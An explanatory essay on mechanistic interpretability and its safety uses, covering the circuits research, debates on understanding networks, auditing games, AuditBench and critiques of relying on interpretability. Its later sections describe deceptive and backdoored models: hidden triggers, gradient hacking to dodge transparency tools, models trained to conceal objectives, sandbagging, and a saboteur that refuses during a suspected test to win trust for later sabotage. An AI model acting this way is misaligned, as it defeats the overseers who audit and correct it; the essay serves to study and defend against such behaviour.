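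Shah drew a more direct conclusion. He had summarised the three claims in August 2020, and he returned to them in early 2021 after several more articles had come out. He called the hand-written curve circuit a "powerful validation" that its author, at least, really did understand the curve detectors. He also thought that understanding 50,000 parameters well enough to rebuild them validated the method more generally, although he had reservations about much larger models. The amount of evidence impressed him too, and he wrote that he was often convinced after three separate kinds, but the researchers would then present three more.

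His remark about the author is the safer of the two conclusions. Rebuilding one circuit shows that the method can produce real understanding, but one family of neurons is too little evidence to tell how often it will.

Much of the disagreement was about how to interpret progress. Pace compared Olah with Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher who had also tried to make machine-learning systems understandable. Olah had made progress and saw no principled reason it would stop before full understanding, while Taylor had made little and saw no principled reason she would get there. Pace also quoted Paul Christiano, who thought a few failed attempts are weak evidence of how hard a problem is, because researchers often solve such problems after ten years of work.

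Olah accepted this as a fair description of his optimism. He wrote that the classic response to him was that he might be making progress on vision models but would fail on models with some further property, such as memory, planning, language or great size. He found this reasonable, more so for some properties than others, and could imagine his line of work stalling. But he recalled that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to really understand vision models, and he worried that sceptics would change the standard each time it was met. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a similar history, saying that for decades conventional wisdom held that nobody could see inside these models. He also acknowledges that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic influences his view.

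The people who doubted that anyone could understand a vision model had been wrong about part of one. That is a good reason to distrust confident claims that networks can't be understood, but a much weaker reason to expect that researchers will understand them completely.

### Could a network be like the Game of Life?

A commenter on Hubinger's March 2020 post raised a different objection, asking whether Conway's Game of Life is interpretable. The game is played on a grid of squares, each either on or off. At every step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. Predicting what one square will do next is easy. But if the grid starts in a random state, there is no obvious way to tell whether a given square will be on after a million steps except by simulating them. The commenter wondered what an interpretability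 tool for this system would look like.

The example challenges the idea that explanations of the parts add up to an explanation of the whole. Someone could explain every square perfectly and still be unable to say anything useful about the grid as a whole.

Another commenter replied that the comparison overlooks an important difference. The commenter said that some computations probably do resist interpretation, such as SHA-256, which converts any message into a string of 256 bits. Its designers wanted the output to look random so that nobody could work back to the message. The physical world, however, is full of large-scale things, such as trees and cars, that recur and behave in similar ways even though their small details differ. A network trained on photographs of that world may well reflect its structure, while the random Game of Life has no such connection to anything outside itself.

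Others also replied that even the Game of Life is easier to predict than it looks. Players have catalogued many stable patterns, which makes prediction much easier. An algorithm called Hashlife also speeds up the simulation enormously by exploiting repetition, whereas nobody has similar shortcuts for SHA-256.

The appeal to the real world is probably the best argument for extending the findings to neurons that nobody has studied. On this argument, InceptionV1's car detector looks for windows above wheels because that is how cars are built. If training generally works this way, the readable neurons are unlikely to be a fluke. But a network can learn a familiar concept and still store it in a form that is hard to read, as InceptionV1 does on a small scale when it spreads a car feature over its dog neurons. Daniel Filan made a similar point about brains in his review of *Chris Olah’s views on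 AGI safety*. He wrote that people have concepts that other people easily understand, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the brain's wiring and chemistry.

The examples also show that "understanding" a program can mean either knowing its rules or being able to predict what it will do. Anyone can learn the rules of the Game of Life in a minute, and programmers can read the published algorithm for SHA-256, but they can't predict the result of either without running it. Reverse compilation is meant to produce code that people can read, while a safety researcher wants to know how a model will behave in situations that nobody has tried. Readable code helps with that only if people can also reason about what it will do.

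Another commenter doubted that newer designs work by building later features from earlier ones. In a residual network, each layer adds a change to a running result, and very deep versions work well. The commenter thought these looked more like a continuous "massaging" of the data than a decision tree that a person could follow. The team did find curve detectors in a residual network, so the design does not prevent readable features near the input. That finding does not settle whether the later layers, where most of the massaging would presumably happen, are readable too.

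### Olah's curve

Even if people could understand all of InceptionV1, a much more capable system might be harder to understand. Olah drew his conjecture about this as a graph of interpretability against model strength.

Very simple models are easy to understand. Linear regression multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results, so a person can read the coefficients directly. More complex models are harder to understand at first. Olah's theory was that these middling models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that only roughly match them. He thought stronger models could express the proper concepts, which would make them easier to understand again. His evidence was that better models seemed to have clearer concepts. InceptionV1, for example, is more interpretable than AlexNet, an earlier classifier. He expected this trend to continue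 until around human-level performance. Beyond that, he expected models to become harder to understand again as they moved on to concepts that were still clear but increasingly alien to people.

The safety argument depends heavily on the curve, because without it, success with an image classifier is weak evidence about AGI. If the classifier is on the rising part of the curve, the systems that worry safety researchers most would be easier to read, at least for a while. Hubinger concluded in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* that if the curve is roughly right, interpretability should be useful up to and including AGI, though perhaps not far beyond it. In his own view, the curve's final fall assumes a human reader, and interpretability might level off or even keep rising if an overseer had help from AI systems.

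Ofer, a commenter, asked where AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's superhuman Go program, belonged on the graph. Olah said he could offer only "wild speculation" without examining the program at length. He thought it must have abstractions that human players lack. But in his experience, the same was true of ordinary vision models until somebody spent a long time studying them, and he had learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart that way. He hoped that people could, with effort, understand AlphaGo Zero's abstractions too. He imagined the graph's downward slope as consisting of abstractions that are extremely useful to anyone who absorbs them but take more and more work to understand.

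On this account, people can in principle understand even "alien" concepts, though doing so takes a lot of work. This claim is hard to test, because any failure to understand a concept could mean that nobody has worked on it for long enough.

Filan was not persuaded by the evidence for the rise. He wrote that powerful image classifiers do appear to use concepts close to human ones, but that it is difficult to reason confidently about those concepts without knowing how the network constructs them. He added that feature visualisation produces bizarre images when the search has enough freedom, which suggested to him that people don't fully understand what the neurons represent.

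### A test with nine vision models

Experimenters can also test the rise that Olah's graph predicts. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured how well people could understand individual units (roughly what the circuits team called neurons) in nine image models. Their starting hypothesis was close to Olah's prediction, though they did not present the study as a test of his graph. They reasoned that larger models have more units to devote to features and may rely less on superposition, so each unit might be easier to understand.

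In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little. The references were either ImageNet photographs or feature visualisations. The participant then saw two new photographs and had to choose which one activated the unit more. If all the strong references showed striped objects, for example, the sensible choice would be the photograph with stripes. The unit's interpretability score was the proportion of correct answers, and guessing would give 0.5.

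The researchers randomly selected 84 units from each model and showed each unit to 30 people. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded those who seemed inattentive. In all, more than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units.

The oldest model was GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters. The largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some models had trained on about a million ImageNet pictures, and others had first trained on 400 million pictures from the LAION collection. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from roughly 60 to 85 per cent.

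Every model scored about 80 per cent when photographs were the references, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the latest designs did slightly worse. Models whose decisions more closely resembled human decisions were no easier to interpret either, which is evidence against the idea that human-like performance brings human-like concepts. When feature visualisations were the references, interpretability seemed to fall as accuracy rose.

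That last result calls for some caution because researchers had developed feature visualisation mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the most important settings for each model, but they could not reconsider every choice and had no accepted method for vision transformers. The results from the photographs don't have this problem, and they showed no sign of a rise.

The 80 per cent score is also less encouraging than it sounds, because the two photographs in these trials came from the extremes of the unit's range, which made the task as easy as possible. When the researchers used less extreme photographs, performance fell sharply. Cammarata's hand labels for one curve detector had shown a similar pattern.

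The study does not test Olah's specific comparison, since AlexNet was not among its nine models. Interpretability may have risen between AlexNet and InceptionV1 and then stopped rising. The study also covers only single units, so it would miss any improvement in features that lie along combinations of units, and it measures whether people can recognise what a unit responds to, not whether they can read its weights. A defender of the curve could even argue that the best classifiers have already passed the peak. But Olah expected better models to have clearer concepts, and he inspected networks largely neuron by neuron. In the most direct test available, much larger and more accurate vision models were no easier to interpret.

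The study also bears on Shah's comparison with variable names. In every model where the researchers could compare the two, photographs helped participants more than feature visualisations did. This was true even for a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images (pictures altered to fool a network), whose feature visualisations were among the most helpful. The names the circuits team gave its neurons were therefore less informative than a few well-chosen examples, at least to people without training.

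### How researchers argue for it now

More recent writers have tried to state the underlying assumption precisely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. ("Mechanistic interpretability" is the current name for research that explains a network's behaviour through its internal causes, as the circuits team tried to do.)

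The argument starts with two sets of concepts: C_M, the concepts a machine uses, and C_H, the concepts a person understands. The difference C_M \ C_H contains the machine's concepts that people don't yet understand. People could learn some of these with effort or a good explanation. The rest form the set of alien concepts, C_A, which nobody could translate into human terms. If C_A is large and the model's behaviour depends on it, interpretability may fail however hard researchers work.

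The strong principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within a certain class of "explanatory complexity". The weak principle is that they can understand most of what is important. Both allow people as much time as they need, along with concise explanations, memory devices and other aids. This is close to what Olah told Ofer about Go, but it makes the possibility of failure explicit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the principle as a conjecture and say that they give no arguments for its truth. They also leave the class undefined, which is a serious gap because anyone could save the strong principle by placing an incomprehensible system outside the class. But they write that a convincing case against even the weak principle should lead researchers to consider changing direction.

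Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to think that networks contain something to explain, which develops the forum reply about trees and cars. They say a system has structure if the process behind it can be described in fewer bits than a list of the observations. For example, an equation and a starting position can reproduce a long table of a pendulum's positions over time. Training data inherits some of the world's structure, and a model can perform well on new data only to the extent that it has learned that structure. Models trained on randomised data can memorise it but never generalise. Good performance on new photographs is therefore evidence that a network has learned some regularity. People may not be able to understand that regularity, however, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a compressed zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original.

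They also set a stricter standard of faithfulness than Goh did. If x_i is the network's activity at layer i and s_i is what the explanation predicts for that layer, then a faithful explanation needs

s_i ≈ x_i at every layer i,

across the inputs it is meant to cover. Matching the final output is not enough, because a different algorithm could produce the same answers. How close the match should be depends on the purpose. Somebody who wants to guarantee the safety of a critical system needs more precision than somebody who wants to steer a model roughly.

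*Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay from January 2026, uses the vision circuits as evidence for a hypothesis about how neural networks learn. Program synthesis means searching for a program that accounts for a set of observations. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal version that considers every possible program and favours the shortest ones that fit, though no computer can carry it out. The hypothesis is that training a neural network achieves something similar in practice, so that networks which generalise do so because they have found compact algorithms built from simple parts.

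InceptionV1, the realistic example, builds its object detectors out of detectors for parts and reuses those parts, so the same early edge detectors help it recognise wheels, faces and buildings. An ordinary program also combines small operations into larger ones and reuses many of them.

The essay's other main example is a small network that adds numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network sees about 30 per cent of them in training. It quickly memorises these and does no better than chance on the others. Then, after much more training, its performance on the unseen pairs jumps to nearly perfect. Researchers who examined the weights found that a trigonometric algorithm had formed at around the same time. The network represents each number a as a position on a circle, using

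cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113)

for a few values of k. It then uses identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y to add the angles for the two inputs a and b. Its score for each possible answer c depends on

Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

When c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so every cosine equals 1 and their sum is as large as possible. For wrong answers, the cosines differ and largely cancel. Removing parts of the network confirms that it relies on these steps.

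This explanation is more complete than any for InceptionV1, because it runs from the inputs to the answer. It is close to the toy test that Wei Dai had asked for in 2019. But arithmetic has a neat algorithm for the network to find, and recognising a dog may not. The vision circuits are more realistic but much less completely explained, so neither example shows a whole network doing a realistic task by a readable program. The essay acknowledges that the evidence shows only that networks can learn such solutions, not that they always do. Researchers also publish the structures they find, which may make structure look more common than it is.

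Stephen Wolfram argues for nearly the opposite view in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* He writes that training typically homes in on "some quite wild computation" that happens to give the right results. On his account, machine learning samples from the many complicated things that simple programs can do and keeps whatever overlaps with what the task needs, rather than building structured mechanisms. If he is right about most networks, they are closer to the Game of Life than the forum reply suggested, and the readable circuits are exceptions. The addition network and the curve detectors show that training sometimes builds structured mechanisms, but they can't show how much of a large network consists of them.

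## Could interpretability catch a model that was deceiving its makers?

Auditing, the safety use that Olah ranked first, does not always require a complete explanation of a network. An inspector who finds one dangerous mechanism can reject the model without understanding the rest. But finding none does not show that the model is safe, because the danger may lie in a part that nobody has understood yet.

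*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* calls an audit a "mulligan", a golf term for retaking a bad shot, because developers can discard a model that fails and train another. Ideally, they would keep auditing as they built more capable systems, rather than waiting until the last moment, so that they found problems early.

How much a mulligan helps depends on how often the audit works. Suppose each training run produces a dangerous model with probability p, and an audit catches a dangerous model with probability c and never rejects a safe one. If developers retrain until a model passes, the chance that they end up deploying a dangerous one is

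p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)].

If half of all training runs produce bad models, and an audit catches 90 per cent of those without rejecting any good ones, about 9 per cent of the models that pass will be bad. If the audit catches none, the figure stays at 50 per cent. A model with a mistaken proxy goal does nothing to lower the catch rate, but a deceptive model might bring it close to zero. Hubinger therefore limited the claimed benefit of auditing to models that are not trying to fool the tools.

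### The auditing game

OpenAI's Clarity team wanted audits that did not rely on luck. According to the same post, the team measured its progress partly with an auditing game for two researchers. One modifies a network, for example so that it labels images containing both dogs and cats as rifles. The other receives only the modified network and must work out exactly what changed, using interpretability tools and without looking at the images the network gets wrong.

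Ordinary testing could easily miss this change. Few ImageNet photographs are likely to show a dog and a cat together, so the network's average accuracy would hardly move. The weights, though, should give it away. Let a be the strength of the network's dog feature and b the strength of its cat feature, each between 0 and 1. The saboteur could add a neuron that computes

max(0, a + b − 1)

and connect it to the rifle score with a large positive weight. A dog alone gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so nothing happens, while a dog with a cat gives 1. An auditor who traced the rifle score backwards would find a neuron fed by dog and cat detectors, which has no obvious business there.

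A real network would make this search harder. InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs, so a connection from a dog neuron to a vehicle's score may be harmless, and the auditor would have to distinguish such connections from sabotage.

Olah hoped that tools which reliably beat a human saboteur in an auditing game would also catch alignment failures more reliably. The post reported no scores from the game. The game also leaves out what makes deception hard to detect, because the human saboteur finishes before the audit starts and the altered classifier does nothing to protect the alteration.

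### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett, another writer on the Alignment Forum, argued in 2019 that transparency tools might fail against a model that understood them. He divided an audit into two steps. A transparency function T turns a model m into a description, which could be a chart, a paragraph or pseudocode. An overseer O then reads the description and decides whether the model is deceptive. The verdict is therefore

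O(T(m)).

The overseer sees only a description T(m) of the model m. If an honest model m₁ and a deceptive model m₂ have the same description, T(m₁) = T(m₂), both have to get the same verdict, no matter how intelligent the overseer is.

A description of a model has to leave things out, since a complete one could be as hard to read as the weights. Barnett imagined a car classifier advanced enough to contain if-statements and to understand its own training. One if-statement checks whether the scene is dark, which looks harmless because it helps the classifier cope with different lighting, so a tool that summarises the model might drop it. But suppose the developers will use the classifier at night and the model treats darkness as the sign that training is over. The summary would then omit a crucial check. Barnett also assumed that the model could influence how training changed its weights, which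 alignment researchers call gradient hacking, and so could put the check where the tool would miss it.

He didn't think better tools would fix the arrangement. A tool too good for any model to exploit could report whether the model was deceptive, and the overseer would have nothing to do. He suggested instead training a deception checker directly on models, much as a generative adversarial network trains one network to spot the fakes another produces. He acknowledged that nobody can train a human overseer this way. Rohin Shah asked what data would train such a checker, and why it would still work on the real models it was meant for.

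Barnett's dilemma overlooks the possibility of a tool that represents a model faithfully but leaves people to interpret the result. The readable code in Olah's analogy would omit nothing important, but somebody would still have to work out what it did. Barnett's argument does apply to the tools that existed, such as feature visualisation, because they produced partial summaries.

Hubinger conceded in his reply that there is little hope of detecting a model that is already plotting against the tools. He wrote that anyone who has to judge an arbitrary finished model has already lost. He wanted to use the tools earlier, to steer training away from deceptive models. Barnett thought this too pessimistic about finished models, but agreed that monitoring all of training would probably make things much safer. Shah sided with Hubinger on the condition that deception develops gradually, because early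 checks would find nothing if a model became skilled at deception all at once.

### When to inspect

In his May 2020 overview of 11 proposals, Hubinger considered what this means for when to inspect a model. In the simplest proposal, developers train an agent by trial and error in an environment that rewards honesty, cooperation and accepting correction. After training, they check the agent with transparency tools and search for inputs that make it misbehave. Hubinger thought these checks could plausibly catch a mistaken proxy but were unlikely to catch deception, because it could be very hard to build tools that still work when a model is trying to trick them.

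Another proposal is to inspect the model at intervals during training. It builds on imitative amplification, in which a person answers questions with the help of a model M, a combination Hubinger writes as Amp(M). Developers train M to imitate Amp(M), the improved model helps the person give better answers, and M learns to imitate those. Whenever the target that M imitates changes, Amp(M) uses transparency tools to look for deception in M.

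This arrangement guarantees that the overseer is at least as strong as anything M has learned to imitate. M could still become stronger than its targets, for example by finding a much more compact way of doing what they do. Even a stronger overseer could miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it. Inspections must also be frequent enough to catch deception as it begins, since a model that became deceptive between inspections could start to disguise itself before the next one.

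Relaxed adversarial training closes those gaps by making the inspection part of the training objective. In symbols, training would minimise something like

L(M) + λP(M),

where L(M) measures how badly M imitates Amp(M), P(M) is the overseer's estimate of the probability that M behaves catastrophically, and λ sets how much that estimate counts. Every update then pushes the model away from whatever alarms the overseer. This takes much more of the overseer's time. On the other hand, intermittent inspections might never find a model transparent enough to pass, whereas this method trains the model to pass.

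That last advantage is also the danger, because the model might learn to satisfy the overseer's tools without becoming safe. Olah and his co-authors had given a similar warning in earlier work on feedback on process, which means correcting how a model reaches its answers. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* compares such feedback to asking students to show their working. A student who learns what the marker likes can produce convincing working that had no part in finding the answer. Hubinger wrote in 2021 that Olah tended to favour keeping transparency tools as an independent check. Developers who train against a tool make it less independent, since the training itself may have produced a good reading.

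There is now some evidence on when this goes wrong. Cundy's *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* describes experiments that trained models against lie detectors, using 65,000 synthetic conversations. Training against accurate detectors produced overwhelmingly honest models, but more than 80 per cent of responses became deceptive when the detectors were poor. Detecting lies in conversations is a narrower task than estimating the risk of catastrophe, but the result suggests both the hope and the warning were reasonable. It also means developers would need to know how accurate their tools were before training against them.

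### Looking for short-sightedness instead

Hubinger suggested that an overseer could check for a simpler property that rules deception out, instead of trying to recognise deception itself. His main candidate was myopia. A myopic model chooses each output by a fixed standard, such as how closely it matches what a person would say, regardless of the consequences.

The robot in the three-by-three grid shows why this would help. It goes to corner A in the first two episodes only because this lets it visit corner B three times later. A myopic robot that wanted B would go there at once, and training would correct it. A model therefore has to stop being myopic before it can become deceptive. An overseer who noticed that change could act while the model still had no reason to hide anything.

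The weak point is that someone has to know what myopia looks like inside a network. The vision studies had found detectors for curves and dog heads, which gave little guidance on how a concern for consequences would appear in the weights. More than a year later, Hubinger wrote that he spent most of his time thinking about what to look for.

### The last 5 per cent

In March 2020, when *Zoom In* appeared, a commenter on Hubinger's post about it worried that researchers might become very good at telling stories about 95 per cent of a network's weights while something important, such as an internal optimiser or deception, went unnoticed in the other 5 per cent.

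Five per cent of InceptionV1 would be 340,000 parameters, nearly seven times as many as in the whole curve circuit. The Clarity team was also far from understanding 95 per cent of the network, since it estimated that it understood fewer than a third of the neurons well.

One reply proposed discarding whatever people could not explain. Researchers could write their own version of the algorithms they understood, as Olah did for the curve detectors, and run that instead of the network. If the new version performed much worse, this would be evidence that the circuits method did not explain the network well. Nobody would have to find the deception, because the unexplained weights would be discarded whatever they were doing. But a developer whose rewritten model performed noticeably worse would have a commercial reason to go back to the original. The commenter did not claim that the rewritten version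 would be free of other safety problems. Someone else hoped that researchers could eventually train networks to be easier to interpret, which might raise the share they could explain to 99.9 per cent and make it safer to delete the rest.

In another reply, a commenter followed Hubinger's reasoning about relaxed adversarial training and argued that something as large as deception would not end up in the unexplained part by accident. Only a model that was already deceptive would have a reason to put it there, and no such model would arise if researchers used the 95 per cent they could explain to steer training away from deception from the beginning. The commenter admitted that a network might still learn to evade the tools because training rewarded it for passing, but expected this to be much easier to deal with than a model that was hiding things on purpose.

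A sceptic answered that important mechanisms in a network may be hard to see by default. Research on adversarial examples had suggested that networks rely on patterns that predict the right label but that people can't see. The sceptic also imagined a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, that had learned a simple set of states and rules for moving between them. Its weights might be very hard to untangle even though the states were central to what it did. The early-prevention argument depends on the first signs of deception being visible. If important mechanisms can be obscure even when nothing is deliberately concealing them, the tools might miss the stage at which prevention is easy.

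People had much the same argument in 2025, about a higher percentage, in the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), an essay by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. One commenter suggested that anyone who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only the part they understood. Another agreed in principle but said that, as far as he knew, no existing explanation accounted for more than 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model it described. A third doubted that "understanding" was a strict enough standard for this to work. In a sparse autoencoder, for example, the exact strength of each feature can carry information that the feature's label leaves out.

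### Moving the game to language models

Argument alone could not settle any of these disputes, but the auditing game offered a way to test them. Hubinger proposed a larger version in *Automating Auditing*, which he wrote in August 2021 for Redwood Research, a new alignment organisation. He thought progress on this game tracked what he cared about more closely than progress on any other goal interpretability researchers were pursuing.

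His version has three human players. The judge specifies how a language model should behave, perhaps just that it should complete text as an average person on the internet would. The attacker produces a model that breaks the specification as badly as possible without the auditor noticing. The auditor can examine the model's internals, but not its training data or the model it came from. The auditor then describes what is wrong with the model, and the judge scores the description.

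In one of his examples, the attacker tries to remove every mention of transformers, the design behind modern language models, from the training data. The auditor tests the model on all of Wikipedia and finds suspiciously low accuracy on the page about machine learning. The auditor then inspects the model's stored knowledge, questions the model, and finds that it knows how BERT, a particular transformer, works but doesn't know the word "transformer". The auditor reports this and gets a high score, even though the attacker meant to remove more than that and thought he had.

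An important difference from Clarity's rules is that Hubinger's auditor may run the model on any input, whereas Clarity's auditor could not look at the network's errors. Hubinger wanted interpretability tools to prove useful in competition with ordinary testing, not to win because testing was banned. The attacker therefore has to find faults that testing would miss. If that proved too hard, the judge could limit the auditor's real text to one source, such as Reddit, and the attacker could aim for faults that appear only on text from other sources.

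Hubinger had a theoretical reason to expect such faults to exist. He cited an example from Paul Christiano that uses RSA-2048, a published number N that is the product of two enormous primes. Nobody knows the primes, but anyone who saw them could multiply them together and check. A model could therefore behave well unless its input contains numbers p and q, both greater than 1, such that

p × q = N.

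No tester can currently produce that input, so testing will not trigger the bad behaviour, though better computers might make it possible to produce the input in the future. Someone who could read the model's algorithm would at least have a chance of noticing the multiplication and what depends on it.

He gave two reasons for using language models. He expected them to be closer to AGI than anything else researchers could work with, and he wanted to automate the auditor. An automated auditor would have to report its findings in words, and he thought a language model had the best chance of understanding another language model. He planned to start with a model such as GPT-J, find some way to show it another model's weights or outputs, and train it on pairs of altered models and correct descriptions. Human judges would later score its reports.

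The proposal also required more of interpretability than the vision studies had. Hubinger called what those studies achieved best-case transparency, the ability to understand some things about a model very well. The circuits researchers could choose what to study, but an auditor has to find whatever the attacker chose to hide, and so needs to know what the tools are missing. Hubinger thought even failure would be useful, because it would give researchers a concrete attack that no auditor could find.

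### Results from the games

The idea took some years to produce results. In July 2024 the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan was still asking, in a title, *What progress have we made on automated auditing?* The best-known auditing game with human investigators followed in 2025, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that objective, then had teams investigate the model without telling them the objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams found it.

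This was encouraging, though one model and four teams are not enough to show which tools made the difference. The game is also hard to repeat with people, since players who know the answer can't play again. Anthropic researchers therefore gave the same challenge to an AI agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. In an example from *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing. According to TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*, single investigations found the root cause 10 to 13 per cent of the time, and combining the findings of several raised this to 42 per cent.

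*AuditBench* is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They trained each behaviour into the language model Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either sample conversations that showed the behaviour or 40,000 invented documents that described it. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, either by showing them examples of not confessing or by a harsher method that also penalised confessions. That gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

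The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses about the target's behaviour and succeeded if any of them was correct. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of target and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tools did not use the target's internals. One had a second model write many different plain-text openings, with no chat format, for the target to continue, and this raised success to 58 per cent. A similar tool that got the target to write the user's messages reached 53.2 per cent, and one that got it to continue an answer somebody else had begun reached 51.6 per cent.

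Interpretability tools helped on the easiest targets, the models that had learned from documents and received the gentler training against confession. On these, the agent's success rate rose from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to an average of 46.9 per cent. The rate hardly changed for models that had learned from conversations and received the same gentler training. On models with the harsher training, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with the tools than without them.

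This result is nearly the opposite of what the safety argument for interpretability predicts, which is that examining a model's internals should help most when the model has learned not to give itself away in conversation. And these models had been trained only against confessing in words, so none had practice at misleading interpretability tools.

Much of the trouble lay in how the agent used what it found. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder turned up features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Another model was sceptical of AI regulation. Using chat alone, the agent exposed this in 1 run out of 16. The sparse autoencoder raised the number to 8 by showing features related to AI governance, but two of the tools that did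 not look inside the model reached 15. Sheshadri and colleagues concluded that the software built to help the agent use a tool matters as much as the underlying technique, though they suggest that it may matter less as agents become more capable. *How to train your model organism*, published in October 2026, separately scores how much relevant information a tool's output contains and how well the agent investigates with it.

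*AuditBench* is limited evidence in either direction. Its main results concern one underlying model. Training a model narrowly on one odd behaviour may also leave unusually clear traces inside it, so behaviours that develop gradually during ordinary training could be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that in *Auditing games for sandbagging* (2025), black-box access (seeing only a model's inputs and outputs) was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. That failure of testing is a reason to look inside models, but it doesn't show that looking inside works.

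### Catching saboteurs without looking inside

The clearest success of 2026 came from behavioural testing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's normal checks would detect a model that was sabotaging the company. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to delete data, break code and do similar damage during Anthropic's internal work, and used two harmless models as controls. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

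Bowman got all five right, and was over 97 per cent confident that each of the three saboteurs was trying to sabotage the company. The automated agent's summary and scores exposed only one of them. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when it averaged over thousands of transcripts. Bowman found it by reading the ones with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

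One transcript closely resembles the grid robot case. A saboteur received an improper order to release another model outside the company. In its written reasoning, it considered that the situation might be a test, and that refusing could earn it trust and more freedom for later sabotage. It then refused. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the model's favour. The reasoning revealed the model's motive because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained their saboteurs to hide anything. They leave for future work models that conceal their aims, or that recognise an audit and behave well until it ends. Their result is therefore good evidence that Anthropic could catch a careless saboteur, but it provides very little evidence about the deceptive model that Hubinger had in mind.

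### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. The reasoning he accepted was close to Hubinger's in 2019, with the added claim that a deceptive model's internal processes would be much harder to fake than its behaviour.

In his 2025 essay, Nanda called this argument an isolated demand for rigour, because it holds behavioural tests to a strict standard and assumes that interpretability would meet it. But superposition makes networks hard to read even when a model isn't trying to hide anything, and the best tools reconstruct its activity with some error. Nanda thought that neither approach would be highly reliable for systems much more intelligent than people without a substantial breakthrough. A commenter pointed to simple detectors, trained on a model's internal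 activity, that had reportedly identified strategic deception with 95 to 99 per cent accuracy. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if such detectors gave more than 99 per cent confidence on new generations of models and in unfamiliar situations.

He did not want researchers to give up on interpretability. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* treats it as one imperfect defence to use alongside others, such as honeypots, which are staged situations that tempt a model to reveal its intentions. The games fit this view fairly well. Interpretability gave auditors some useful leads but was seldom the best tool, and no auditor faced a model that had learned to disguise its internals. Interpretability may still improve, since *AuditBench* tested only particular tools used by one small model.

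Part of Hubinger's reasoning still holds despite Nanda's criticism, because behavioural tests can't trigger a fault like Christiano's and a deceptive model would have reason to pass them. But the criticism undermines the inference that interpretability can therefore be trusted. By December 2025 Nanda's own team had stopped aiming for complete understanding of models, as he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). One of his reasons was Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could tell when it was being evaluated, in which the simple method of adjusting the model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods.

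## What was microscope AI, and did the vision results make it credible?

Microscope AI is a proposal to look inside a model to learn what it has picked up about the world, whereas an auditor looks inside to decide whether people can safely use it. Olah ranked microscope AI last of the four uses of interpretability he described in 2019. But it depends more than the others on the claims of the vision studies, because it is useless unless people can understand what a network has learned.

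### Learning from a model without using it

The proposal works like this:

1. Developers collect data about something they want to understand, and train a model to predict it.
2. They use transparency tools to check that the model only predicts, and is not searching for ways to achieve some objective.
3. They use the same tools to find out what the model has learned about the data.
4. People use that knowledge to decide what to do.

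*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* outlines microscope AI but leaves open whether software could make some of the final decisions. Hubinger added the check for optimisation in his 2020 overview.

Olah liked to explain the idea with Google Translate. A system that translates well has learned a great deal about how languages work, and a microscope would be an interface to what it has learned. A linguist might use the microscope to study a pattern of grammar without translating anything.

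Safety researchers already had names for other alternatives to agents. An oracle AI only answers questions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed the "tool AI", with Google Maps as his example. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes his definition in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Tools and agents both calculate

A* = arg max_A P(A, D),

the action A that scores highest on some measure P, given the data D. An agent then carries out A*. A tool displays it, and the user can take the suggested route or ignore it.

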